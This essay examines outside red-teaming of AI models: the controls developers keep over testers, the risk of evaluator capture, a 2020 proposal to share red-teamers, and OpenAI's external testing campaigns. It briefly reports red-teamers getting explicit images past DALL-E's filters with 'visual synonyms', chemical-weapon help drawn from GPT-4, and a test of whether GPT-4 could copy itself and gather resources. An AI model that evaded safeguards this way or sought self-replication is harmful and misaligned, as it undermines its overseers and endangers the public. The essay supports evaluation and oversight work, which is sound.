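# Red-teaming AI systems with outside professionals: sharing the cost and keeping the evaluators independent

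## What outside red-teaming is and where a developer can control it

Red-teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in a system by acting as an adversary or a demanding user would. AI developers do it before and after releasing a model. Red-teamers try to get the model to produce something harmful or false, then report what worked so that the developer can fix the weakness. Some red-teamers are the developer's own staff. Outside red-teamers are people or organisations, paid or unpaid, that the developer does not employ.

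Outside red-teamers bring skills that a developer lacks. Sharing these people between companies, as a group of researchers proposed in 2020, could also spread a cost that a small firm would struggle to afford alone. But the developer often chooses them, tells them what to look at, pays them and reads their report first. How freely they can judge the developer depends a good deal on who controls these steps.

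### From war games to chatbots

The US military coined the term "red-teaming", according to Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024). It assigned some of its own people to play the enemy in war games, and the team was called red because the enemy was the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the usage to the 1960s at the latest, with a blue team standing for the United States. The practice is older than the term. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces it to the Prussian military's tactical war games in the early nineteenth century. Gillespie and colleagues mention a possible earlier origin in the Devil's Advocate, an office the Catholic Church set up in the thirteenth century to challenge the case for proposed saints.

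Computer security adopted the method. In June 1997, for instance, the US Defense Department ran an unannounced exercise called Eligible Receiver 97, in which the National Security Agency played the red team and mounted mock cyber attacks. In a cyber exercise, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, people with hacking skills try to gain unauthorised access to a particular target. Success is easy to recognise because they either get in or they don't. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested extending the method to AI, and its use in AI spread quickly once chatbots reached the public.

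It is much less clear what "getting in" would mean with a chatbot. Testers usually try to make the model produce something its developer does not want, but people disagree about what counts as a failure. In an executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, President Biden defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", often done "in collaboration with developers of AI".

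### Four ways to test the same chatbot

Imagine a pharmacy chain whose chatbot answers customers' questions about medicines. Its developer could have it tested in at least four ways.

- A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The developer runs a thousand questions on drug interactions and the bot gets 93% right. Anyone can repeat the test next year and compare, but the score is silent on whatever the thousand questions left out.
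- In expert probing, a specialist explores what the model knows. A hospital pharmacist spends an afternoon asking what she would ask a trainee, follows up on the answers that sound too smooth, and discovers that the bot knows the standard doses but forgets to ask about kidney disease.
- In red-teaming, a tester claims to be a nurse on a night shift, builds up trust over twenty messages, and coaxes the bot into advice that its rules forbid.
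- An audit is a check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, ending in a reported judgement. Suppose the company has promised that the bot refers anyone who mentions an overdose to an emergency line. An auditor samples the conversation logs, interviews the responsible staff, and signs a report on whether the company keeps the promise.

Evaluation is the general term for the first three, and covers any planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. These terms overlap in practice. CSET notes that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing a system to learn what it can do. The pharmacist starts red-teaming once she sets out to make the bot fail.

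Feffer and colleagues cite earlier work on red-teaming, according to which it "is not an audit" and people share less about possible vulnerabilities when they mistake it for one. That seems plausible, since staff will hide weaknesses from an inspector that they would show to someone helping them practice. Red-teaming can also prove that a flaw exists but never that there are none, as CSET points out. If the pharmacy bot survives a week of attacks, the company has learned only that these particular people did not break it that week. Friedler, Singh and colleagues therefore warn in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* against treating the exercise as a seal of approval.

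### Who comes in, and what they can find

Security professionals examine the systems around the model. In the pharmacy case, they would want to know whether the bot can reach the prescription database and whether a customer could use it to read someone else's record. They are used to combining small weaknesses into a successful attack. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), cyber red teams have a more mature practice than AI red teams and pay attention to the parts of a system that contain no AI. But it also cites a literature review in which no paper described a cyber red team exploiting an AI component. A company that hires a good security firm may therefore still have a model that nobody has properly attacked.

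Domain experts, such as biologists and physicians, can tell whether an answer in their field is right when an engineer might not. *Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes a bioweapon recipe. Someone has to judge whether the recipe would work, and a developer without that knowledge can raise a false alarm as easily as miss a real danger. Gillespie and colleagues observe that employees who do red-teaming generally understand how models work but may have little training in law, history, languages or ethics, and that their employers don't reward them for acquiring it.

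The wider AI community means independent researchers, students, hobbyists and ordinary users. Friedler and colleagues argue that finding "unknown unknowns", failures nobody thought to look for, takes people with enough distance from the system's development. Gillespie and colleagues report that social media platforms that first relied on their own employees to spot harmful content often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. But having many outside testers doesn't guarantee that they will cover every risk. Feffer and colleagues studied six red-teaming exercises and found that crowds with limited time focused on whatever was easy to break, so harder risks might not be tested at all. Expert teams had looser time limits and sometimes received versions of the model without its safety guardrails.

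Outsiders also have the advantage, at least in principle, of being able to speak openly. An employee may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment, or to raise a concern in public without breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

In a survey of 51 experts from AI laboratories, academia and civil society, cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98% agreed that laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says third parties can confirm its members' safety claims, use independent methods and add expertise. Using outsiders can also save money, since red teams are expensive and smaller companies may not be able to keep one. Some of the saving comes at the testers' expense. Gillespie and colleagues note that companies have compensated outside experts with prestige, job prospects or API credits (free use of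 the model) instead of money.

### The five control points

Rumman Chowdhury heads Humane Intelligence, which has helped run public red-teaming events. In a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, she complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Inviting outsiders is not enough to fix this. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argue that the developer must also give up some control, and they name the decisions this involves. If pay is counted separately from selection, these decisions give five questions that one can ask about any exercise.

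1. Who selects the testers? Fazelpour and colleagues imagine three teams testing a healthcare chatbot: engineers from a competitor, researchers from an academic lab, and advocates for patients whom the health system serves badly. Each would look for different things. A developer who wants to avoid the advocates' findings need not ban them, and one who never thinks of inviting them gets the same result.

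2. Who sets the scope, meaning the risks, models and questions that testers may examine? A system can look free of discrimination simply because nobody had the job of looking for it. Most exercises also test a model on its own, CSET says, which leaves out the product built around it.

3. Who grants access, and how much? Access covers the versions of the model, its reasoning traces, training records, conversations with staff, and time. Whoever controls it holds what Anderljung and colleagues call a de facto veto over the whole activity. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that as of December 2025 most evaluators saw only what an ordinary user sees. Time can be just as scarce. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's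 Astra model before its public release and ended up with four. A standard that several evaluators have adopted, AEF-1, puts the time often necessary at 20 business days or more.

4. Who pays? Payment need not be cash. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, takes no money from AI companies, but it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". How much the source of payment can change a verdict is something that economists have tested directly, on auditors of industrial firms in Gujarat.

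5. Who approves publication? A developer may hold a redaction right, a contractual right to have information removed from an evaluator's report before it appears. SecureBio limits this right in its own rules: developers see the report early and can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Such rules are voluntary. In only half of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied did the public get to see specific examples of the harmful behaviour.

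A developer can have good reasons to control each of these points. Wider access raises the chance that someone steals or leaks the model. A detailed report on biological weapons could help a reader who wants to make them. Evaluators make mistakes, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors in a draft. But a control should go no further than the reason for it requires. The points also interact, since freedom to choose methods is of little use to an evaluator who has only four days.

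### How capture happens without dishonesty

Developer capture occurs when evaluators' choice of questions, effort or reporting serves the developer they should be checking. It can happen in several ways, none of which requires anyone to act unreasonably or in bad faith.

Friendly selection can make a developer's evaluators gentler without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer works with ten evaluators and each year replaces the two who were hardest to deal with. Those two will tend to be the ones who asked for awkward access and argued over wording. After a few years the evaluator pool (all the people and organisations able and allowed to test the developer's models) will be gentler, even if no individual evaluator has changed her mind. Brundage and colleagues worry about a more deliberate version, in which companies shop around for a favourable auditor, and they propose standardised contract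 terms to hinder it.

Scope is usually narrowed a little at a time. Because SecureBio would have so little time with Astra, it reduced the scope of its assessment and disclosed the reduction. That was an honest response to a bad schedule, but some questions still went unasked, just as they would have if OpenAI had removed them.

Financial dependence is the form of control with the longest record outside AI. Brundage and colleagues point to the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other fields, a common rule of thumb treats a client as a possible threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. A specialist AI evaluator might struggle to stay under that limit because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator can also earn money from a developer through other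 business. NPR notes that the consulting firm Accenture, announced by Anthropic as an embedded evaluator in September 2026, already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies.

Staff also move between evaluators and developers. Someone who used to work at a developer, or hopes to, may share its assumptions about which risks are serious and may be reluctant to embarrass former colleagues. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre alongside some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period between the two kinds of job. Brundage and colleagues favour one for moves in either direction, but they concede that the pool of experts is small and would let recent employees work as subcontractors in narrow technical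 roles.

The hardest form of developer control to detect is self-censorship by evaluators who want to keep their access. An evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill for access to the next model has a reason to choose the milder of two defensible phrasings or leave a marginal finding for later, even if she writes nothing false. METR's remark about cordial relationships shows that this incentive exists, but a softened report would be stronger evidence. An outsider is unlikely to identify such a report, because the harsher phrasing or omitted finding would never have been written down.

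In November 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed ASPIRE, an early checklist against such failures. Access means that outside scrutinisers can use the relevant versions of a model, including the base model before safety training, can fine-tune it, and can get background information about it. A searching attitude means that they explore and try to break things instead of only running standard tests, which a company can game, as Volkswagen did by building cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. Proportionality to the risks means more scrutiny for more capable, more novel or more widely used models. Independence covers the control points above. Resources are time, money and computing power. Expertise includes knowledge so specialised that, in biosecurity, perhaps only a few government bodies have it. Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months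 of external scrutiny or red-teaming before deployment for frontier models of that period. SecureBio's four days were one evaluator's share of the process, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is still large.

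## The 2020 proposal for a shared community of red-teamers

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies share red-teamers. Its 59 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Intel, though authorship did not imply endorsing every idea. Many AI companies had published ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to check whether the companies followed them. The paper therefore looked for ways to support "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and argument. Four of its ten recommendations concerned institutions: outside audits, red-team exercises, bounties for reporting bias and safety flaws, and sharing information about AI incidents. The lead author, Miles Brundage, then worked at OpenAI and later led *Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 report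 cited above.

### What the authors proposed

Developers find it hard to prepare for "unknown unknowns", including weaknesses that a malicious user could exploit. People who did not build a system may find it easier to think like someone attacking it. Some labs already had red teams in 2020, but few developers knew much about threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how) or adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs designed to fool a model).

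The 2020 proposal recommended that organisations with enough money have their own red-teamers, because AI systems differ a great deal. It also suggested experimenting with "a community of AI red teaming professionals" from different organisations and backgrounds. The community would focus on one well-defined part of AI that several organisations work on. Language models were a natural candidate, since their developers had already discussed the risks with each other in 2019.

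The proposal listed three expected benefits. Members would gain broad knowledge of the field, which would help them recognise attacks that work against many systems and send regular recommendations to everyone, including organisations outside the community. Developers would split the cost, so a smaller organisation could use a red team, or a better red team, that it could not afford alone. Closer collaboration could also make it easier to share information about security incidents. Cybersecurity already had a precedent in MITRE's ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of tactics that real attackers have used.

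The proposal contains two separate ideas. The first is a community that would publish best practices, study cases together, hold workshops and argue for helpful policies. A professional association could do all of that without testing anyone's model. The second, which the cost argument depends on, is a team that several developers pay for and that tests each developer's systems. The authors did not say who would employ this team, choose its members or approve its reports. They formally recommended only that organisations run red-team exercises and share their practices and tools.

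Independence was not the main purpose either. The paper left independent judgement to auditors, and its discussion of bounties a page later describes red-teaming as a way of bringing "internal resources" to bear on risks.

### Antitrust law and the independent third party

Competitors who cooperate can get into legal trouble even when their reasons are good. In an appendix on US antitrust law, Brundage and colleagues explain that courts ask whether an agreement unreasonably restrains trade, judging by its effect on consumers. Courts have consistently rejected safety as an excuse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the engineers argued that price competition between them was unsafe, and the Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the law. An agreement among AI labs to delay their releases would therefore be hard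 to defend by citing the dangers of AI.

A shared red team is easier to defend under antitrust law. US antitrust authorities accept that competitors can do some good by sharing know-how and economies of scale, as a shared team would. But an engineer from one lab who spends a month testing a rival's unreleased model will also learn a good deal about what the rival plans to sell and when. According to the proposal, exchanging such plans could break the law, and procedures should set out exactly what participants may share.

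Twelve of the proposal's authors returned to the subject in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, published in *Science* in December 2021. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) observed that AI red teams still worked mostly inside large companies and government labs, and that experts in different organisations rarely exchanged experience. They again saw room for a shared community of red-teamers, which could grow out of the existing one in cybersecurity. They added that an independent third party could carry out the red-teaming "to address antitrust concerns".

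The 2020 proposal gives the idea of a third party only one sentence. Presumably the third party would see each lab's secrets and pass on only general lessons, so that rival labs never saw each other's plans. This would be an important change to the proposal, because an organisation separate from every lab has a better chance of judging them freely than a team of their employees, even if the original reason for the separation was legal. The organisation would still need funding.

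### What sharing would save

Neither publication gives figures for the cost argument, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose a standing red team costs $2 million a year, whether or not it is busy, plus $100,000 for each model it tests. Suppose also that eight labs each have two models to test a year.

| Arrangement | Standing team, per lab | Testing two models, per lab | Total per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
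| One lab alone | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $2,200,000 |
| Eight labs sharing one team | $250,000 | $200,000 | $450,000 |
| Eight labs sharing two teams | $500,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |

The eight labs would spend $17.6 million in total on separate teams, compared with $3.6 million on one shared team. The entire $14 million saving comes from not having to hire seven more standing teams, with their salaries between projects, secure computers, attack tools and management. The cost of testing each model stays the same, because someone still has to spend the hours with it. If more labs joined, each lab's bill would fall toward $200,000 but never below it.

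One team might not be enough, though. Eight labs with two models each a year would have sixteen models to test. At AEF-1's 20 business days each, testing them one after another would take 320 business days, and a year has only about 250. The team would have to test several models at once, or the labs would have to pay for a second team. Even with a second team, each lab would spend less than a third of what its own team would cost. Sharing would save nothing if every lab had enough work to keep a whole team busy.

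### What real exercises cost

Real prices would be better, but they are hard to find. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, interviewed experts and companies and took part in some exercises itself for its discussion paper *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024). It found no firm that publishes the full cost of running an exercise. Feffer and colleagues also found no complete monetary costs in their six case studies. They point out that this makes planning harder for outside organisations, which cannot tell whether they could afford the work.

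Some figures are public. According to Ofcom, OpenAI had 50 domain experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each and "apparently" paid them about $100 an hour. Fees would then total $50,000 to $200,000, excluding OpenAI's own staff and computing. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour over eight months and collected nearly 40,000 prompts. Meta had 350 people red-team Llama 2, about 20 of them from an internal team. None of these figures shows what a standing team costs, so the $2.0 million above remains a guess.

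Ofcom also worked through a fictional case in which a large social media service tests a new chatbot for content that promotes eating disorders. It estimated that the service's first exercise would take 143 person-days. Of these, 43 would be spent assembling the team, setting objectives and writing scenarios, and 100 running the attacks, analysing the results and drafting the report.

Preparation is the easiest part to share. If eight such services prepared together once and then each tested its own chatbot, the total would fall from 1,144 person-days to 843, a saving of 26%. The saving in the dollar example was about 80%. The gap is mainly because Ofcom counted only the days that people spend on the exercise. A standing team also has to be paid between exercises, and sharing saves the most on that pay.

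A developer that can hire good red-teamers by the day has much less reason to join a pool. One developer told Ofcom that it had used an outside safety firm for its exercises, and Ofcom thinks most companies, even small ones, should be able to afford some useful form of red-teaming. A firm with many clients also spreads its fixed costs across them, much as a pool would, and the clients don't have to agree on anything with each other. The pool makes more sense for rare skills. A company that needs a virologist for two weeks a year will find it expensive to employ one, and may not be able to hire one at short notice.

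### How the bill is split, and who avoids it

Equal shares would deter the organisations that the proposal was meant to help. A frontier developer could easily afford $450,000, but that might be more than a small company's entire safety budget.

The pool could instead charge each lab in proportion to its revenue. Suppose the largest lab has half of the group's combined revenue and pays half of the $3.6 million. Its $1.8 million share is less than the $2.2 million it would spend alone, so it has a reason to join. The other seven labs, if they are of similar size, pay about $257,000 each. But the pool then depends on one member. If the largest lab left, the other seven would have to pay $3.4 million, or about $486,000 each, and some might leave too. The pool's managers would know this when they received a harsh draft report on the largest lab's model, and might feel pressure to soften it even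 if nobody threatened them.

Even with equal shares, each of eight labs would supply 12.5% of the pool's income, which is about the level at which auditors, by their usual rule of thumb, see a threat to independence. As a compromise, each lab could pay for testing its own models, and only the standing cost would be divided by size. The largest lab would then pay $1.2 million, a third of the budget instead of half.

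Some labs might prefer not to pay. Under the proposal, the community would send its general recommendations to outside organisations, and a lab that gets these for free has less reason to contribute. If one of eight equal payers left, it would save $450,000 and the others would each pay about $36,000 more. If four left, the remaining four would each pay $700,000. The pool could refuse to test the models of labs that don't pay, which would keep some of them in. But it can't withhold its general recommendations without giving up the first benefit claimed in the proposal.

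Sharing information about incidents has a similar problem. A developer that reports its own failures may be embarrassed by them, and its competitors can learn from the report. It has little reason to report if it doubts that they will do the same. Avin and colleagues call this "a classic collective action problem". They suggest that until regulators require such reports, developers could make them anonymously to a trusted third party, and they mention the Partnership on AI's incident database as an early experiment.

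Compulsory payment would deal with free riding, and it could also protect the testers if someone other than the developers decided where the money went. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several proposals of this kind, including public or pooled funding of audits, a regulator that keeps a list of auditors and assigns them in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) treats collecting the money, allocating it, selecting qualified evaluators and paying them as separate steps. A pool that only handled collection could still let its biggest contributor pick the testers.

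According to the 2020 paper, funding would be difficult. Its section on audits lists the audited companies, the industry's large firms and taxpayers as possible sources of payment, and leaves the choice to a future task force. One option it mentions is a "regulatory market", in which private overseers compete to achieve goals that a government sets.

### Scope, secrets and shared blind spots

Brundage and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their proposal. They asked how broad the community should be and how it would handle proprietary information, and they noted that the two questions are connected. They gave the example of self-driving car companies, which have a lot to gain from pooling what they know about failures because they face similar dangers on the same roads, but which are also close competitors with secrets to protect. A community with a broader subject would contain fewer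 direct rivals, but its members would have less to teach each other.

As an alternative or a supplement, the 2020 proposal suggested that companies set up shared resources and share only information that isn't proprietary. This would preserve some of the learning but give up the joint testing of unreleased systems, and with it most of the cost saving.

In a footnote, they warn that collaboration could lead red-teamers to use methods that are too similar, "contributing to a false sense of security" when those methods miss something. In another example with invented numbers, five testers look for a particular flaw, and each has a 30% chance of finding it. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%, so at least one of them finds it 83% of the time. If all five use the same method and succeed or fail together, they find it only 30% of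 the time, no more often than a single tester would, though all five must be paid.

Clean reports from identical testers can give a developer a false sense of security. Suppose there was a 50% chance before testing that the model had this flaw, and testers never report a flaw that isn't there. Five clean reports from independent testers lower the chance to 14%, but five from identical testers lower it only to 41%. A developer who mistakes identical testers for independent ones will therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about three.

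Real testers fall somewhere between these extremes. A pool could push them towards the wrong one, because the community was meant to encourage testers to train together, share tools and publish best practices, and people who do so will come to work in similar ways. The same blind spot would then affect all eight labs instead of one.

A pool could resist this by hiring people from different fields and having some of them test a model before they see what their colleagues tried. That would cost more than running one well-practised routine on every model, and so would use up some of the saving from sharing. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says in its report on third-party assessments that agreement between independent parties strengthens confidence in a model's safety when they reached it through different methods.

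### The developers' objections

In December 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how it should carry out its duties under President Biden's executive order, including its work on red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues analysed the replies and found that technology companies and civil society groups both wanted red-teaming to include diverse perspectives, but disagreed about how much of it outsiders should do.

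Google wrote that "external red-teaming should only be required or recommended where necessary and technologically feasible", but did not explain how to assess feasibility. It wanted time to fix flaws before testers reported them. It also argued that many flaws need never become public, unless users had to act on them or an attacker had already exploited them and affected users or customers. Intel preferred to begin with technical AI experts and professional red-teamers and bring in domain experts as needed, to control the work's cost and priorities.

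Civil society groups replied that outsiders should take part throughout a system's life, including at the start. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, asked for red-teamers who resemble the system's expected users, and for people experienced in breaking models' safeguards to work with domain experts. Mozilla, best known for the Firefox browser, wanted independent audits and red-teaming, and tools to help outside teams do them.

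*FLARE-AI* (2026) adds that independent testers far outnumber a company's own staff, can respond quickly when a new problem appears and have no conflict of interest. But the paper distinguishes them from evaluators under contract to a developer, whom it calls second parties. Red-teamers in a pool that developers paid for could bring new expertise, but they could not claim to be free of conflicts of interest.

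Pooling red-teamers answers Intel's objection better than Google's. Intel worried about the cost of domain experts, and several companies can share an expert whom none of them needs all year. Google objected partly to opening its models to outsiders, and a shared team might make it more reluctant because the same people would also work for its competitors.

Feffer and colleagues also raise a reason for using outsiders that considerations of cost and feasibility leave out. An internal team has conflicting interests and may never recommend that the company hold back a model. An outside team is more likely to recommend it but usually has no power to enforce the recommendation. All six exercises they studied uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest mixing insiders and outsiders, and requiring disclosure of what the team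 recommended and what the company did in response.

### What has been built since

The shared team proposed in 2020 does not seem to exist, but parts of the idea do. Developers now have a common body, the Frontier Model Forum, and its report on third-party assessments encourages them to use outsiders for expertise or capacity they lack.

The Forum makes the same argument about cost as the 2020 proposal, that outside specialists let a developer draw on expertise "without maintaining large standing teams across every possible risk domain". The two differ in who controls the arrangement. In the Forum's report, developers engage assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most useful, and give them only the minimum information necessary. Each developer can therefore save money on specialists without joining a pool that might limit its choice of testers.

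The Forum also says that few organisations can do this work, and that the field still needs sustainable funding and agreed ways of sharing findings while protecting commercial secrets. Distributing costs and sharing information were two of the three benefits expected from the community proposed in 2020. The Forum has put some money into outside research. In October 2023, it and philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, with new techniques for evaluating and red-teaming models as an early priority.

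Governments have gone further in making funding for evaluators independent of developers. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tests companies' models and safeguards at public expense, and its US counterpart has made a testing arrangement with Scale AI, a private company. When taxpayers fund the testing, labs cannot refuse to pay their share or threaten to withdraw it. Developers can still refuse access, however, and Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation continues to rely on "the goodwill of a small group of high-value frontier companies".

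They also complain that current plans concentrate on those companies and on catastrophic risks, and neglect the many organisations that build AI into their own products and services. The 2020 proposal was meant to help small organisations most. They have at least gained some shared tools. In May 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, a platform that, according to Ofcom, includes databases of prompts and ready-made code for running benchmark tests. A small company can use these without hiring anyone, but it still needs people who can invent attacks that aren't in the databases.

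## OpenAI's invited experts: a pool chosen by the developer

The largest AI developers recruited their own people to invent new attacks rather than wait for a shared pool to supply them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, invited outside experts to test its image generator DALL-E 2 in early 2022, and has since published much about whom it invites, what it asks them to do and what they sign. Under this arrangement, a single company holds all five control points.

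### From fifty experts to four hundred

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training. More than 50 took part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model. OpenAI approached them because of their earlier research or work experience in fields that included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, economics, law, education and healthcare. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI's red team*. Each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the work, which comes to roughly 500 to 2,000 hours for the whole group.

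OpenAI admitted that choosing people this way had skewed the group. Most had advanced degrees or industry experience, and most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought this had probably affected how the experts interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. It also suspected that its search had favoured risks that academics and AI firms already worry about.

OpenAI next issued an open call for its Red Teaming Network on 19 September 2023, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023). The announcement (OpenAI, 2023) listed 26 fields of interest, from child safety to steganography (hiding messages inside other content). OpenAI wanted people with expertise in a relevant field, a passion for AI safety, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest, but did not require technical skills. Members could give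 as little as five hours a year, and OpenAI would pay them for time spent on projects. Applications closed on 1 December 2023.

Membership did not entitle anyone to test a model. OpenAI picks members for each project by what it calls "the right fit", and it told applicants that it would emphasise new perspectives from one campaign to the next. New people bring new attacks, but a member who stops getting invitations cannot tell whether OpenAI found her too critical or just wanted someone new. A member who wants more invitations may therefore hold back criticism.

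Like the community proposed in 2020, the network let members discuss red-teaming practice with each other between campaigns. But they all worked for the same developer, so companies did not share the cost. Non-disclosure agreements also limited what members could tell people outside the network.

OpenAI's later groups were larger. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports more than 100 outside red-teamers, who came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages and worked from early March to late June 2024. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's figure of more than 9,000 hours by over 400 external testers and experts. That averages about 22 hours each, well within the range for GPT-4. But SC Media reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had put the red-teaming of GPT-5 at about 5,000 hours. OpenAI may have counted different things each time, and outsiders have no easy way to tell which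 figure describes the work better.

### A campaign, step by step

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs a campaign, its term for a red-teaming effort aimed at one model or one area of concern.

OpenAI staff start with threat modelling, before most of the outside experts arrive. They review early test results, abilities they expect to have improved, past problems with the company's content policies and likely uses of the product. Ideally, they attach a hypothesis to each area to be tested, stating who or what might cause which harm to whom.

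Internal teams then generally set the first priorities, since they have seen the early results and know how the company built the model. Outsiders can refine or widen these priorities once they join. For o1, a family of models trained to reason at length before answering, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists four areas for testing: resistance to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), prompts about planning real attacks, the natural sciences, and the model's ability to do AI research.

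OpenAI uses these priorities to decide whom to invite. For GPT-4, it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the possibility that the model could act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. Because OpenAI sets its priorities before choosing experts, a risk that staff leave off the list may have no specialist in the group to argue for adding it.

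Testers' findings also depend on which version of the model they use. A version without safety training can reveal dangerous abilities early, but it is awkward to use, and the findings may be out of date by launch. OpenAI's domain experts had trouble getting anything useful out of the base version of GPT-4. Later versions let testers attack the safeguards, though even a nearly finished one may lack the monitoring and account bans that protect the live product. Only the released product has all of these protections, but the public can already use it.

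OpenAI also gives testers instructions and an interface. In an exploratory campaign testers may try whatever they like, but in a more structured one OpenAI specifies the topics, the kind of attacker to imagine and how to present findings. The interface also influences the results. An API, which lets software connect to the model, allows testers to run thousands of prompts automatically, while a chat window shows them what a customer would see. Ahmad and colleagues note that a chat window encourages exploration, while a data-labelling form steers people into specific tasks.

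Each tester records findings in a set format, usually with the prompt, the model's answer, a category, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating. Staff then check whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave. Testers and developers can disagree about what is acceptable, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, and the developer then decides what counts as a flaw.

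Finally, staff turn some of the findings into repeatable tests. With DALL-E 3, a language model rewrote each user's request before passing it to the image generator. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the ones outsiders had written. It then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the language model refused or sufficiently rewrote any request that broke the rules. This way, a few people's work can help test later models at little extra cost. Ahmad and colleagues consider this critical because human red-teaming takes so much time and money.

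The practice has continued with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which OpenAI says it checked against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A score like this can show that OpenAI fixes the weaknesses people have found, but it is weaker evidence about attacks nobody has tried yet. If no outsider tested an area, there are no prompts from it to reuse, so a gap in one campaign can carry over to the next model.

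### What the outsiders found

Outside red-teamers have found problems that OpenAI needed to fix. They got sexually explicit pictures past DALL-E's defences by using "visual synonyms", words for things that look like whatever the system blocks. OpenAI strengthened the defences before releasing the system. With GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, red-teamers noticed that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI then built checks that detect when the model uses a voice other than its approved ones.

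GPT-4's testers found that the model could read and write encoded text, such as Base64, which represents data as letters and digits. This led OpenAI to study whether one model could encrypt a message and another could decode it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

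Some of these tests needed a specialist. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He then connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to make the compound. Lauren Kahn, a defence researcher, was surprised by how much detail the model gave when helping with a cyberattack on military systems. She and other security testers told Murgia that the answers became considerably safer during the months of testing, which suggests that OpenAI acted on what they reported.

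Ahmad and colleagues don't compare the outsiders' findings with what internal teams already knew, so it is harder to say how many of those findings staff would have missed. The visual synonyms are among the clearer cases, because they defeated a safeguard the company had already built.

### How a narrow scope hides flaws

The effect of a narrow scope is easy to underestimate. In an invented example, a model has 100 flaws, ten in each of ten risk areas, and the developer's brief covers six of those areas. The developer's testers find 83% of the flaws they look for, the same rate as the five independent testers in the earlier example.

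The testers will find about 50 of the 60 flaws in the six areas and miss the other ten. Nobody will look for the 40 flaws in the four areas the brief left out, so half of all the flaws will remain undiscovered. The developer fixes the 50 and truthfully announces that outside experts tested the model in its highest-priority areas and that it has fixed every problem they reported. A reader who knows how good the testers are, but doesn't realise that the brief left out four areas, would guess that about ten flaws remain rather than 50.

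Expanding the brief from six areas to eight would help more than hiring better testers. The original testers would find 66 flaws with the broader brief, while even testers who missed nothing would find only 60 with the six-area brief.

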